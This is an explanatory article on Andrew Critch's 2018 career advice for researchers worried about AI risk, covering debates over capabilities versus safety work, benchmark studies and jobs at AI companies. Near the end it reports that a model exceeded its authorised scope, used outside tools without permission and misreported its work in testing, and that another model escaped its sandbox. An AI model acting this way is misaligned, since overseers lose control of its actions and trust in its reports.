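# Andrew Critch's 2018 career advice for junior researchers worried about existential risk from AI

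## What the post says and where it came from

*Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* is a short post about how people who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence should begin their careers. Rob Bensinger published it on 12 May 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Apart from a brief introduction, the text is an email that the AI researcher Andrew Critch had sent him in a private thread, published with Critch's permission. LessWrong's moderators later "curated" the post, or selected it for prominent display, saying that it was concretely helpful to people who advise others and that it identified a reasoning mistake that is easy to make. Within ten days of its publication, Rohin Shah had linked to it in his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of work on making AI systems do what people want.

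The "x-risk" in the title is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Critch also relies on a distinction between capabilities research and safety research, which he does not define. Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them do what people intend and avoid catastrophic harm. Career advisers use the term "career capital" for the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make a person's later work more effective. Critch never uses the term in the email, but anyone who summarizes his advice as "get good at machine learning first" is treating it as advice about career capital.

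### Critch, Bensinger and a very small field

Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. According to his online biography, he then traded stocks by algorithm for about a year and was a research fellow from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control. In 2017 he moved to the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell leads, and he was working there full-time when he wrote the email. He had also co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps research groups with their operations. Raymond Arnold introduces him as the Initiative's founder in *"Taking AI Risk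 Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a 2018 write-up of Critch's wider views. Bensinger worked on communications at MIRI, so he had been Critch's colleague.

Very few people did this work at the time. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) tallies the budgets of organisations that worked explicitly on existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 nearly all the work took place at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. Total spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. There were fewer researchers than those sums suggest, because companies paid high salaries. MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016. Google DeepMind probably came second, with the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, most of whom had only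 just arrived. The tally leaves out people in mainstream computer science who worked on verification or transparency for reasons other than AI safety.

Other counts support this. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes this estimate and disputes it, arguing that it leaves out much relevant university research. By 2025 the field had grown severalfold, to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). That analysis is unreliable for the early years because its author counts each organisation's present staff from the year it began. This method gives about 50 people for 2015. A reader who was around then guessed at most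 30, and the author agreed that 50 was too high.

A student who wanted to work on AI safety in 2018 had only a handful of groups to apply to, while mainstream AI research had far more places. An adviser could easily suggest that a worried student go into mainstream research, and Critch's email is about that suggestion.

### One email, two audiences

Critch begins by objecting to the practice of telling people who "really care about AI safety" to go into capabilities research. He makes an exception for very junior researchers, who may use general AI research to improve their skills until they can contribute to safety, and he refers the reader to a post titled "Leveraging Academia" for more on this.

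Critch's reason is that he fears these people will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their ordinary work is relevant to safety. If enough of them do so, a company or a university department fills up with people known for their concern, and everyone around them gets the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem. His reason is not that they will speed up AI in some marginally harmful way, or that they will fail to change their employer's culture and end up discouraged.

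Much of the rest of the warning is about rationalisation, which means finding reasons for work one already wants to do without checking whether those reasons hold. Critch illustrates it with researchers who worry about climate change and nuclear war. He closes the warning by attacking the slogan that people should do AI themselves so that they are around to make it safe, an attitude he calls standing nearby.

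Here the audience changes. Everything up to this point, he explains, was "advice about what advice to give". To a person who is worried about AI and is thinking about a research career he wants to say something different, and he states outright that he does not wish to discourage that person from going into capabilities research. What follows is a plan in two steps:

1. Get into a good graduate school for AI research, and learn whatever helps you personally to understand AI safety, without worrying yet about whether you are contributing to it. (Readers who care more about AI ethics or existential risk may put those in its place.)
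2. Once you know enough to contribute, turn towards results that other people in the field might find insightful, and start to think about what their social effects would be.

Critch calls the early stage "consume" mode and the later one "produce" mode. The change is gradual, since he speaks of shifting one's focus "somewhat" from learning to contributing.

Critch tells advisers not to send worried people into capabilities research, and a few paragraphs later he tells worried people that they may go. The two pieces of advice are consistent because they concern different reasons for joining. Someone who joins an AI group "because I care about safety" has a claim to live up to from the first day and will feel some pressure to describe the work so that it fits, while someone who joins to learn has made no such claim. Critch addresses the same worry in the second half of the email, where he twice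 tells the individual to avoid rationalising early work as useful to safety.

The division doesn't directly address an experienced engineer who cares about safety and is considering a capabilities job. Such an engineer is not a very junior researcher building up skills, and the two steps assume a reader at or near the start of graduate school. The engineer can only infer Critch's view from what he tells advisers. Presumably, he would say the job does nothing for safety unless the work itself is safety research.

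### "Build mainstream skills first"

Critch's email is mostly about self-deception, but the post is usually summarized as "build mainstream machine learning skills first", which makes it sound like advice about training. The summary gets the order right, since Critch wants people to learn before they try to contribute and names graduate school in AI as the place to do it. But about the first two thirds of the text, before the change of audience, has almost no guidance on what to study or where. Bensinger's title probably encourages the misreading, because readers who expect career advice for junior researchers will look for the numbered steps near the end.

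The short version also changes the test for what to learn. Critch tells students to ask which gaps in their own understanding of safety most need filling, whereas a student who wants mainstream skills would ask which skills the field or an employer values. He warns that the answer to his question may be idiosyncratic and may differ from what the field needs to progress. The two tests will often lead to the same courses and projects, certainly in the first year or two of a doctorate. They give different answers for a student who could spend another year raising a benchmark score and get a respectable publication out of it, but would understand safety no better at the end.

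Critch also doesn't argue for credentials in the email. He recommends a "good" graduate school without saying what makes one good, and he never claims that a degree, a famous university or a list of papers will lead to opportunities later. He values a student's first results because they fill gaps in the student's own mind. He titles the first step "Learn by doing", and he is content for students to produce things of little value to anyone else if that is how they learn.

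### What he had told people before

Readers who think Critch cares about credentials may have got the idea from his earlier posts, where the question is less clear-cut. The first, *Deliberate Grad School*, which he wrote in 2015 while at MIRI, responds to friends interested in rationality, effective altruism (the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and existential risk. They kept telling him that graduate school was a waste of time and that people could learn whatever they needed through deliberate practice outside an institution. Critch agreed that a doctorate would not by itself make anyone do good, but he thought it could still be very productive for a self-driven person who used the time deliberately.

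Critch recommends a doctorate largely because of the free time it can offer. Students in mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science have a great deal of it if they can pass the qualifying exams quickly, whereas biology and chemistry require laboratory hours that even a clever student cannot always shorten. Students can spend this time on high-impact topics even if the thesis has to be about something more popular. Critch used his to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality, which he thought he could not have done while working a nine-to-five job or at a startup. He also recommends watching how productive researchers work, and teaching calculus to students who have no particular interest in the teacher, as practice for presenting unfamiliar arguments about AI safety. From his own adviser, Bernd Sturmfels, he learned to pass a rough draft quickly back and forth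 with a co-author instead of agonising over each revision. He mentions university rank once, noting that a top-ten American school will have world experts whose talks a student can attend.

The last of his eight points is a reminder that one need not stay in academia. Professors run graduate schools, so students see the path to becoming a professor most clearly, and they may start choosing topics that will win them a good postdoctoral position. Important topics that few people study are often unfashionable, and students who want such a position tend to avoid them. Critch had been offered his first choice of position and had turned it down. He later thought he might have done more valuable work during his doctorate if he had decided beforehand not to take that path. This is close to the concern in the 2018 email that an institution's expectations can distort a person's sense of which work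 matters.

When *Deliberate Grad School* appeared on LessWrong, one reader was struck by how much value in academia he had failed to notice. Another complained that he had long been objecting to the site's anti-academic sentiment, which he traced to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. For this audience, even the basic advice to go to graduate school was a correction to a low opinion of academia.

The next post, *Interested in AI Alignment?*, places much more weight on admission to a particular university. Critch wrote it when CHAI was "just forming" and he was still at MIRI. He invites readers to apply to Berkeley for a doctorate in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics, or for a postdoctoral position in one of several other fields. He promises to personally help anyone who gets in find an adviser who will support research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what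 people intend. He says he could not have made that offer with confidence two years earlier, because few tenured academics would take on such a student. He will not help with the application itself, because his time is limited and he considers getting into Berkeley "a reasonable filter" for deciding whom to spend it on.

A third post, which Critch wrote after he had joined CHAI, is for mathematics students at other leading universities who do not want to move. By then, Critch reports, too many people were considering the field, and too few were working in it, for him and most of his colleagues to mentor everyone who wrote to them. He suggests that students start by themselves:

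- read the basic arguments about AI and existential risk, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*;
- choose three to ten technical papers from CHAI's bibliography;
- develop technical writing skills, either by publishing "something (anything)" at a top AI conference or by working out their own methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

Critch advises asking for a visit once the writing impresses people at CHAI, MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. He lists publication as a way to develop a skill, and offers unpublished independent thinking as an alternative, although the "(anything)" looks like advice to collect a credential when read out of context.

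Some readers still suspected that people were being selected by prestige. *notes (from a very jr researcher) on alignment training pipeline* points out that Critch described his correspondents as students at "top schools", and asks whether he was leaving part of the selection to admissions offices. One commenter replied that the whole point of the mathematics post was to let people earn attention through good writing. Another pointed to the sentence about Berkeley as a filter. Each was right about the post they had in mind. Critch did use admission to ration his time, which is understandable given how many people ask for it, but he offered no evidence that admissions committees can recognise a promising safety researcher, and the junior researcher had never seen anyone argue that they can. Critch left both the filter and the offer of mentorship it applied to out of the 2018 email.

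## When research counts as work on safety

Critch does not number the steps of his warning to advisers, but there are five of them:

1. Advisers tell people who care about AI safety to go into AI research because they care.
2. The newcomers feel pressure, from themselves or from others, to describe their ordinary work as relevant to safety.
3. They find reasons why it is relevant and do not check whether those reasons hold.
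4. Companies and university departments fill up with people who have a name for being concerned.
5. Everyone else concludes that somebody is dealing with the problem.

The harm comes when a gap in research stays open because people believe someone is filling it. Critch's argument doesn't depend on the more familiar fears that newcomers will speed up AI or become discouraged in their jobs, so he can set those fears aside.

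*Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* contains no data for any of this. Critch's evidence for the unchecked reasons is what scientists in other fields have told him. For the false sense of security, he appeals to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after seeing them often. But he needs a different claim, that people who often see worried colleagues come to believe the problem is under control. That is plausible, though he doesn't argue for it.

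### Tree roots and voting theorems

Critch has met environmentalists who study the roots of a more or less random kind of tree in a more or less random place and say they are working on climate change. He doubts that the work will help, mostly because of how they answer when he asks about it. Some are unsure but feel that it must be relevant somehow. Others say that X might help with Y, which might help with Z, which might help with the climate, and that defending the relevance of their work is not their job. He contrasts them with climate scientists who have estimated, at least implicitly, their chance of soon discovering a bacterium that could safely remove excess carbon from the atmosphere.

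His second pair of examples comes from political science. Some researchers who worry about nuclear war spend their time on a minor generalisation of an edge case of a voting theorem, and admit when asked that nobody will ever use it. Others start from a geopolitical outcome they want and work out in detail what would have to happen to bring it about.

A researcher can therefore pass Critch's test with either a rough estimate of the chance of success or a chain of steps that starts from the outcome. A chain that starts from work a person already wants to do proves little, because enough "might help" links can connect almost any project to almost any goal. A project can pass even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Critch approves of the scientist's attempt to discover the right bacterium because the scientist has faced up to how unlikely success is.

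Critch is happy for society to pay for the research on tree roots, as long as everyone agrees to call it intellectual freedom and development rather than the prevention of climate change.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a doctoral student plans to spend two years building a tool that detects when an AI system is hiding its intentions from its operators. A Fermi estimate, which multiplies together a guess for each step, might look like this, with invented numbers.

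| Step | Guess |
|---|---|
| The tool works on today's systems | 10% |
| It still works on much more capable systems | 20% |
| A leading developer adopts it | 20% |
| The developer would not otherwise have had anything as good in time | 25% |
| If all of that happens, the fall in the probability of an existential catastrophe | 1 percentage point |

The product is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one chance in 100,000. That is small for one project, but if all of the roughly 600 people who did technical safety work in 2025 took on two-year projects of this value, they would finish 300 a year and lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points each year. The estimate also helps the student see where the plan is weak. A few conversations with developers about what they would adopt could change the third guess a lot, and would take much less than two years.

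The total is unreliable. If each of the five guesses is three times too high, the total is 243 times too high. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel, the total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The last guess is the least reliable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI when nobody knows how productive safety research is, treats the protection that a month of research provides as its central unknown, because nobody has measured it. A student who badly wants to build the tool can also pick numbers until the project looks good, which makes the estimate another rationalisation. Guesses from a colleague with no stake in the project would be a better check.

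The test also disfavors basic research whose uses become clear only later. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post about research into the inner workings of AI models, argued that the most important breakthroughs almost never come with an advance account of their effects, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to supply one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of natural language generation, which was once a niche topic and now "practically defines AI itself". Critch's position partly answers this objection, since he would let Darwin do the research and object only to calling it safety work prematurely. But a funder or student who used the test to choose projects would reject Darwin's.

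The post that drew the comment, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a team doing roughly what Critch asks for. The company's interpretability researchers report that they have given up the ambition of fully reverse-engineering models. They now choose problems that they think stand in the way of a good outcome from advanced AI, and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tests that stand in for the real goal. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that they changed course partly because a simple technique had beaten more complex ones in work on whether a model notices that people are testing it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) includes a "theory of change" for this agenda, a short statement of how the work is supposed to reduce risk. Writing one down is an improvement on "it seems relevant somehow", although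 a researcher can do so without checking it.

### The objection from data efficiency

The most substantial objection in the comments was that Critch separates capabilities research too sharply from safety research. The commenter gave the example of making machine learning more data-efficient, so that a system learns from fewer examples. Teaching a system what people value will require examples of those values, and if it needs a huge number of them, developers in a race may cut corners. A very data-efficient system might work out what someone wants from a few examples. The commenter knew of no safety agenda that included this work, which looks like capabilities research.

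The commenter was unsure whether safety researchers should work on data efficiency, but thought such questions mattered more than much existing safety work. The commenter argued that prototypes built with current techniques would soon be obsolete, and that a search for security flaws would find only those specific to one kind of system. The commenter suggested that someone in the 1980s who wanted future computers to be secure might have done best by promoting an alternative to the programming language C, whose way of storing text caused many security holes. The equivalent for AI would be to list the approaches that might replace deep learning, score each on properties such as transparency and resistance to attack, and then promote or improve the most promising.

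Another commenter replied that the scores would mostly be "no" or "maybe if we did more research", because researchers were still looking for any competitive approach with these properties. The first commenter answered that nobody had put even a blog post's worth of effort into trying.

They also argued about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. If deep learning were unusually vulnerable to these, that would be a reason to promote something else. One participant cited a paper by Gilmer and colleagues. *Adversarial Spheres* (2017) proved that on a simple dataset, any model with a small constant error rate can be fooled by alterations whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. If this holds generally, ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack are nearly the same problem, so work on one is also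 work on the other. The first commenter doubted that it does. If the inputs are a white sheet and the errors are red dots, the same amount of red can form many tiny dots, so that every white point is close to one, or a few big dots that most white points are far from.

### Changing the date or changing the outcome

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered a similar claim the following year. Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind had said that reliability problems come up everywhere in machine learning, so people who work on capabilities are also helping with safety. In his response, which Bensinger (2019) posted in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, Christiano agreed that making AI systems more capable and getting them to do what people want are tightly linked. But he distinguished work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that changes the trajectory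 of development. He argued that if everyone did a little more AI research of every kind, the same events would happen a little sooner. The average piece of AI work therefore does almost nothing to change the trajectory, "almost by definition", and making an average product work better has roughly no net effect.

This lets Christiano accept that the two kinds of research overlap and still tell people to choose their problems carefully. He wants them to look for problems that companies can leave unsolved and still make money. A system that misunderstands its user is a bad product, so its developer will fix it. He worries more about a system that understands what its user wants but is not trying to help. Data efficiency is a poor choice by this standard, because every company that pays for data already wants it. The commenter could still reply that a capability may do more good if it arrives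 before a race begins than if it arrives during one.

Critch reasoned in much the same way when he rated whole research areas in 2020. He gave each area one score for how much contributions to it help prevent existential catastrophe and another for how much a person learns from it, and called the scores entirely subjective. Research on keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions got 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, since companies need it to sell products and will pay for it anyway, but 4 for educational value. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent, got 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value, while accountability in machine learning got 8 and 3. So a student may have good reason to study an area even when there is little reason to call the work a contribution, as Critch had told students in 2018.

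### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used measurement rather than argument to examine the boundary between safety and capabilities research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as that model's capabilities score. They then ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how closely the safety and capabilities rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable of any two models always scored as safer, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to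 score as less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
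| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of tests of general ability correlated at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability, so a company can raise its "safety" score by training a bigger model. They call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". One cause they list is very close to Critch's fear: research by safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the safety label by default, even if it would pass for ordinary capabilities work under other researchers' names.

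The numbers are also relevant to the 2018 argument about adversarial examples. Resistance to older kinds of attack rose with capability, and on one set of naturally confusing photographs the correlation with ordinary accuracy was 97.9%. Resistance did not rise with capability for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, or for attacks that an algorithm optimises against a model. Both commenters were partly right, but they could not have found out which part was right by arguing. Ren and colleagues draw the same lesson, and they distrust verbal reasoning that starts from a distant risk and works back to a research problem. This is awkward for Critch, because such reasoning is one of his two ways to pass the test.

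They point out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Nor does a high correlation show that a particular technique is useless, since the technique might make a model safer without making it more capable. They also left out research on transparency because it lacked established benchmarks.

Later studies support the general finding, with some qualifications. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it refuses harmless ones, measured something separate. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that whether a safety benchmark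 tracks capability can depend on the metric. On a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, one metric correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 and another at 0.16. Always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690 on the headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models.

### What safety researchers work on

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still have little to do with catastrophe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for well-known risks, while two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most report a simple pass rate, and Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

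*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) make up 72% of them. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, deal with deceptive AI, controlling untrustworthy AI, biological risk or tests for dangerous capabilities. The count gives Critch weaker support than these figures suggest, because it covers academic venues, and safety researchers publish a good deal as blog posts and company reports. Much interpretability research also aims to detect deception eventually. Counting topics can't show whether it will succeed, which is the kind of question Critch wants researchers to ask. Interpretability is the largest category, at 35%, and falls within the transparency research that Ren and colleagues could not measure.

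*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from late 2024, is much harsher. It argues that most safety researchers work on what is easy, like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. In one of its invented cases, Alice spends months on a hard problem, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob picks an easier problem, gets results and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, it fills with people like Bob, even if nobody is fooling themselves. Critch's warning doesn't account for this selection effect, and if the essay is right, honest self-examination will not be enough to fix the problem. The essay also describes people who avoid a hard problem and rationalise the choice afterwards. But it takes the state of the field as given and suggests how it came about, without providing evidence.

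### Critch's argument in 2024

In the 2018 email, Critch exempted technical safety researchers from his criticism of standing nearby. He later withdrew the assumption behind that exemption. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) argues that no area of technical research, including safety and alignment, is safe or helpful in itself. An AI system that faithfully does what its user intends will help a user who intends to build something dangerous. Tools for understanding models help developers build the next model faster. Critch adds that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them to ship products. He does not think that getting powerful AI earlier is always worse, so he also rejects the idea that research lies on a single scale from making humanity safer to speeding up AI.

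He asks instead for a social model, an explicit account of who will receive an idea and what they will do with it. He offers no quick way to make one. The student with the detection tool would have to add at least one more effect to the estimate, and it could be negative, because a company that trusts the tool might release a more powerful system sooner than it otherwise would have.

One commenter objected that research on making AI systems obedient can still be worthwhile. If these systems are much more likely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody chose than by obeying the wrong people, then making them obedient lowers the total risk, even though some of the people they obey will be dangerous. Critch's post gives reasons to take the danger of obeying the wrong people seriously, but it does not estimate which danger is larger.

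## Whether it helps to work where AI is built

Critch's case against standing nearby rests on three claims about people who go into AI so that they will be around to make it safe:

1. Their presence doesn't make the technology less dangerous, unless they do technical safety research.
2. Their presence makes other people feel safer than they are.
3. The same attitude leads people to start rival AI projects in new places, so that they can stand near those too, and the extra competitors make the race to build AI worse.

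Either claim can be true without the other. An unknown engineer may achieve nothing for safety but also reassure no one, and a company founded by careful people may do excellent safety research and still spur on its rivals.

### A job that is "roughly a wash"

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours made the case for such jobs in his 2019 interview with Paul Christiano, which Bensinger posted on LessWrong. Wiblin thought that someone with a doctorate in machine learning who can't yet get a job focused on safety should probably take one that just advances AI in general. The job would bring them to the cutting edge and build their career capital, and they could move to alignment later. Meanwhile, their work would speed everything up slightly, which Christiano considered roughly neutral for the long term.

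Christiano thought this was basically right, although he was somewhat hesitant about advice to do something neutral now to gain an opportunity later. He imagined a world with twice as many people in AI, half of whom really cared about the long term. He would prefer that world because he expected its AI field to handle problems better. The main drawback would be less time to think about alignment.

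Critch and Wiblin hardly disagree about career capital. Critch tells junior people that they may go into capabilities research to learn, and Wiblin would let someone who already has a doctorate do the same. The main disagreement is about what worried people do once they are in the field. Christiano's argument that they would improve it depends on them acting on their concern, while Critch expects many of them to carry on with ordinary research and call it relevant. Christiano's example is also persuasive partly because it involves half of a field, which is enough people to change what the field rewards, whereas a career adviser talks to one person at a time. Christiano thought the argument could also work for smaller groups, and that the first people to join might even do the most good relative to the downsides, but he didn't explain how a small minority would change anything.

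Wiblin saw "a bit of a trap" in his own advice, because people tend to get stuck in what they are doing and convince themselves it is useful. Someone who plans to switch to safety later may therefore never do it. This extends Critch's worry about rationalisation to a whole career. Christiano agreed, and said he would be even happier if the people who cared about the long term worked on it directly.

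Wiblin also asked whether people who worried early would matter for long, since their colleagues might come to share their views as the risks became obvious. Christiano expected beliefs about the risks to converge more than values. He argued that if everyone who cares about the long term stays out of AI, the field's priorities will remain different from theirs.

Bensinger was more worried than Christiano about speeding up AI, and said he would consider a general acceleration bad news. He also thought it healthy for people to give some weight to not destroying the world themselves. But when asked, he said this wasn't an argument against taking a general AI job. Critch's recommendations seemed "broadly reasonable" to him, though he was uncertain about them and knew of no agreed view at MIRI.

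### 80,000 Hours becomes more cautious

For its 2022 collection *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and their views differed widely. One thought that capabilities work mainly hastens "the destruction of everything", and that this far outweighs any good influence on colleagues. Another thought that the skills a junior employee gained would probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities would do harm.

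That second expert had still noticed that people at such companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another expert could imagine someone joining OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, making friends there and ending up believing that AI risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument they would have accepted at the start. This expert would still recommend a capabilities job for learning, provided the person kept up with people who worry about existential risk, but would recommend taking one to lobby for safety only if the job was very senior.

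One respondent tried to estimate the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work brings later developments forward by about an hour and a half. That is probably much too low for a gifted engineer at a company that trains the largest models, who contributes more to progress than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) quotes the argument but warns that people can use this kind of reasoning to justify unethical actions.

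80,000 Hours substantially updated that guidance in August 2024, and its recommendation is now "it's complicated". It favours jobs in alignment research, some governance work, information security, and designing policies for releasing models safely. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, including scaling up models and marketing, unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, because a company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, and doing harmful work better makes things worse.

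An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?* listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as one of three main advantages. 80,000 Hours has since dropped it from the list and now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. This mostly agrees with Critch's first claim, but Critch makes an exception only for technical safety research. That exception is too narrow, because someone who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model reduces risk without doing any research.

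### Staff who left and staff who spoke up

Working at an AI company, doing safety research there, and having authority over what the company does are different things, and OpenAI's history has examples of each.

In spring 2024 several senior people left OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than humans. According to 80,000 Hours, they complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly had not provided it. The company dissolved the team after the resignations. The people who left had been doing the research that Critch exempts from his criticism, but they had no authority to make the company keep its promise.

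Their case is also the best evidence for Critch's second claim, although it doesn't fit exactly. 80,000 Hours took the events to suggest that OpenAI was investing less in safety than many people had thought. The safety team and the public promise behind it had falsely reassured outsiders. Critch had blamed this kind of reassurance on worried people who do other work, but safety researchers can apparently have the same effect if their company doesn't give them what they need.

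Outsiders learned about this partly because the researchers left. But before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or admitting they had signed. Anyone who signed could quit in protest and still be unable to correct the impression they had given by working there. OpenAI stopped the practice after a public outcry.

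A few months earlier, in autumn 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman regained control and replaced the board. This is evidence against the view that ordinary staff have no influence, because they turned out to have more than the directors. But they had it only because so many of them acted together, and they used it to bring Altman back.

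Staff have also had influence on a smaller scale. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which appeals to people at AI companies to use their position, reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. It also names two people who became influential after leaving. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Both careers support Wiblin's argument that experience inside a company is valuable later, but neither person had the general engineering job he was discussing. Such an appeal also naturally features successes, and the people who joined, meant to move on and stayed are much harder to count.

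### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that in testing the model took actions through outside tools and services without asking permission, and tried to hide what it had and hadn't done.

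Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced. Safety staff therefore had a part in the decision, which is a better result than the superalignment team got. Research and some authority made the difference, because the researchers had test results to point to and the company had a standard that the results could fail. An engineer in another part of the company who was merely worried about deception would have had neither, so the case doesn't support working at an AI lab just to be close to where AI is built.

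It also doesn't show that safety staff could have stopped a release that the rest of the company wanted. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. A better test would be a model that customers were happy with and only the safety team opposed.

OpenAI became more cautious over the summer, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company was testing it. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that by mid-August the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety. The pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes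 on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked the shift to the security failures, resignations, and warnings from former researchers that had spread widely online. If that is right, both the accident and people who had left the company helped to change its behaviour.

OpenAI's new caution had limits. On 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which disclosed early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. The decision on GPT-6.1 may not be final, since Gangwar noted that OpenAI could still launch the model later.

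### Joining Anthropic with reservations

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimates at least a 10% chance that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

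He joined anyway because he thought he might do more good there than elsewhere. He believes Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but doesn't think his decision depends on that. He cares more about whether his own work there would do good, and he knows safety researchers whose work seems worthwhile to him even though he thinks their companies are worse than Anthropic.

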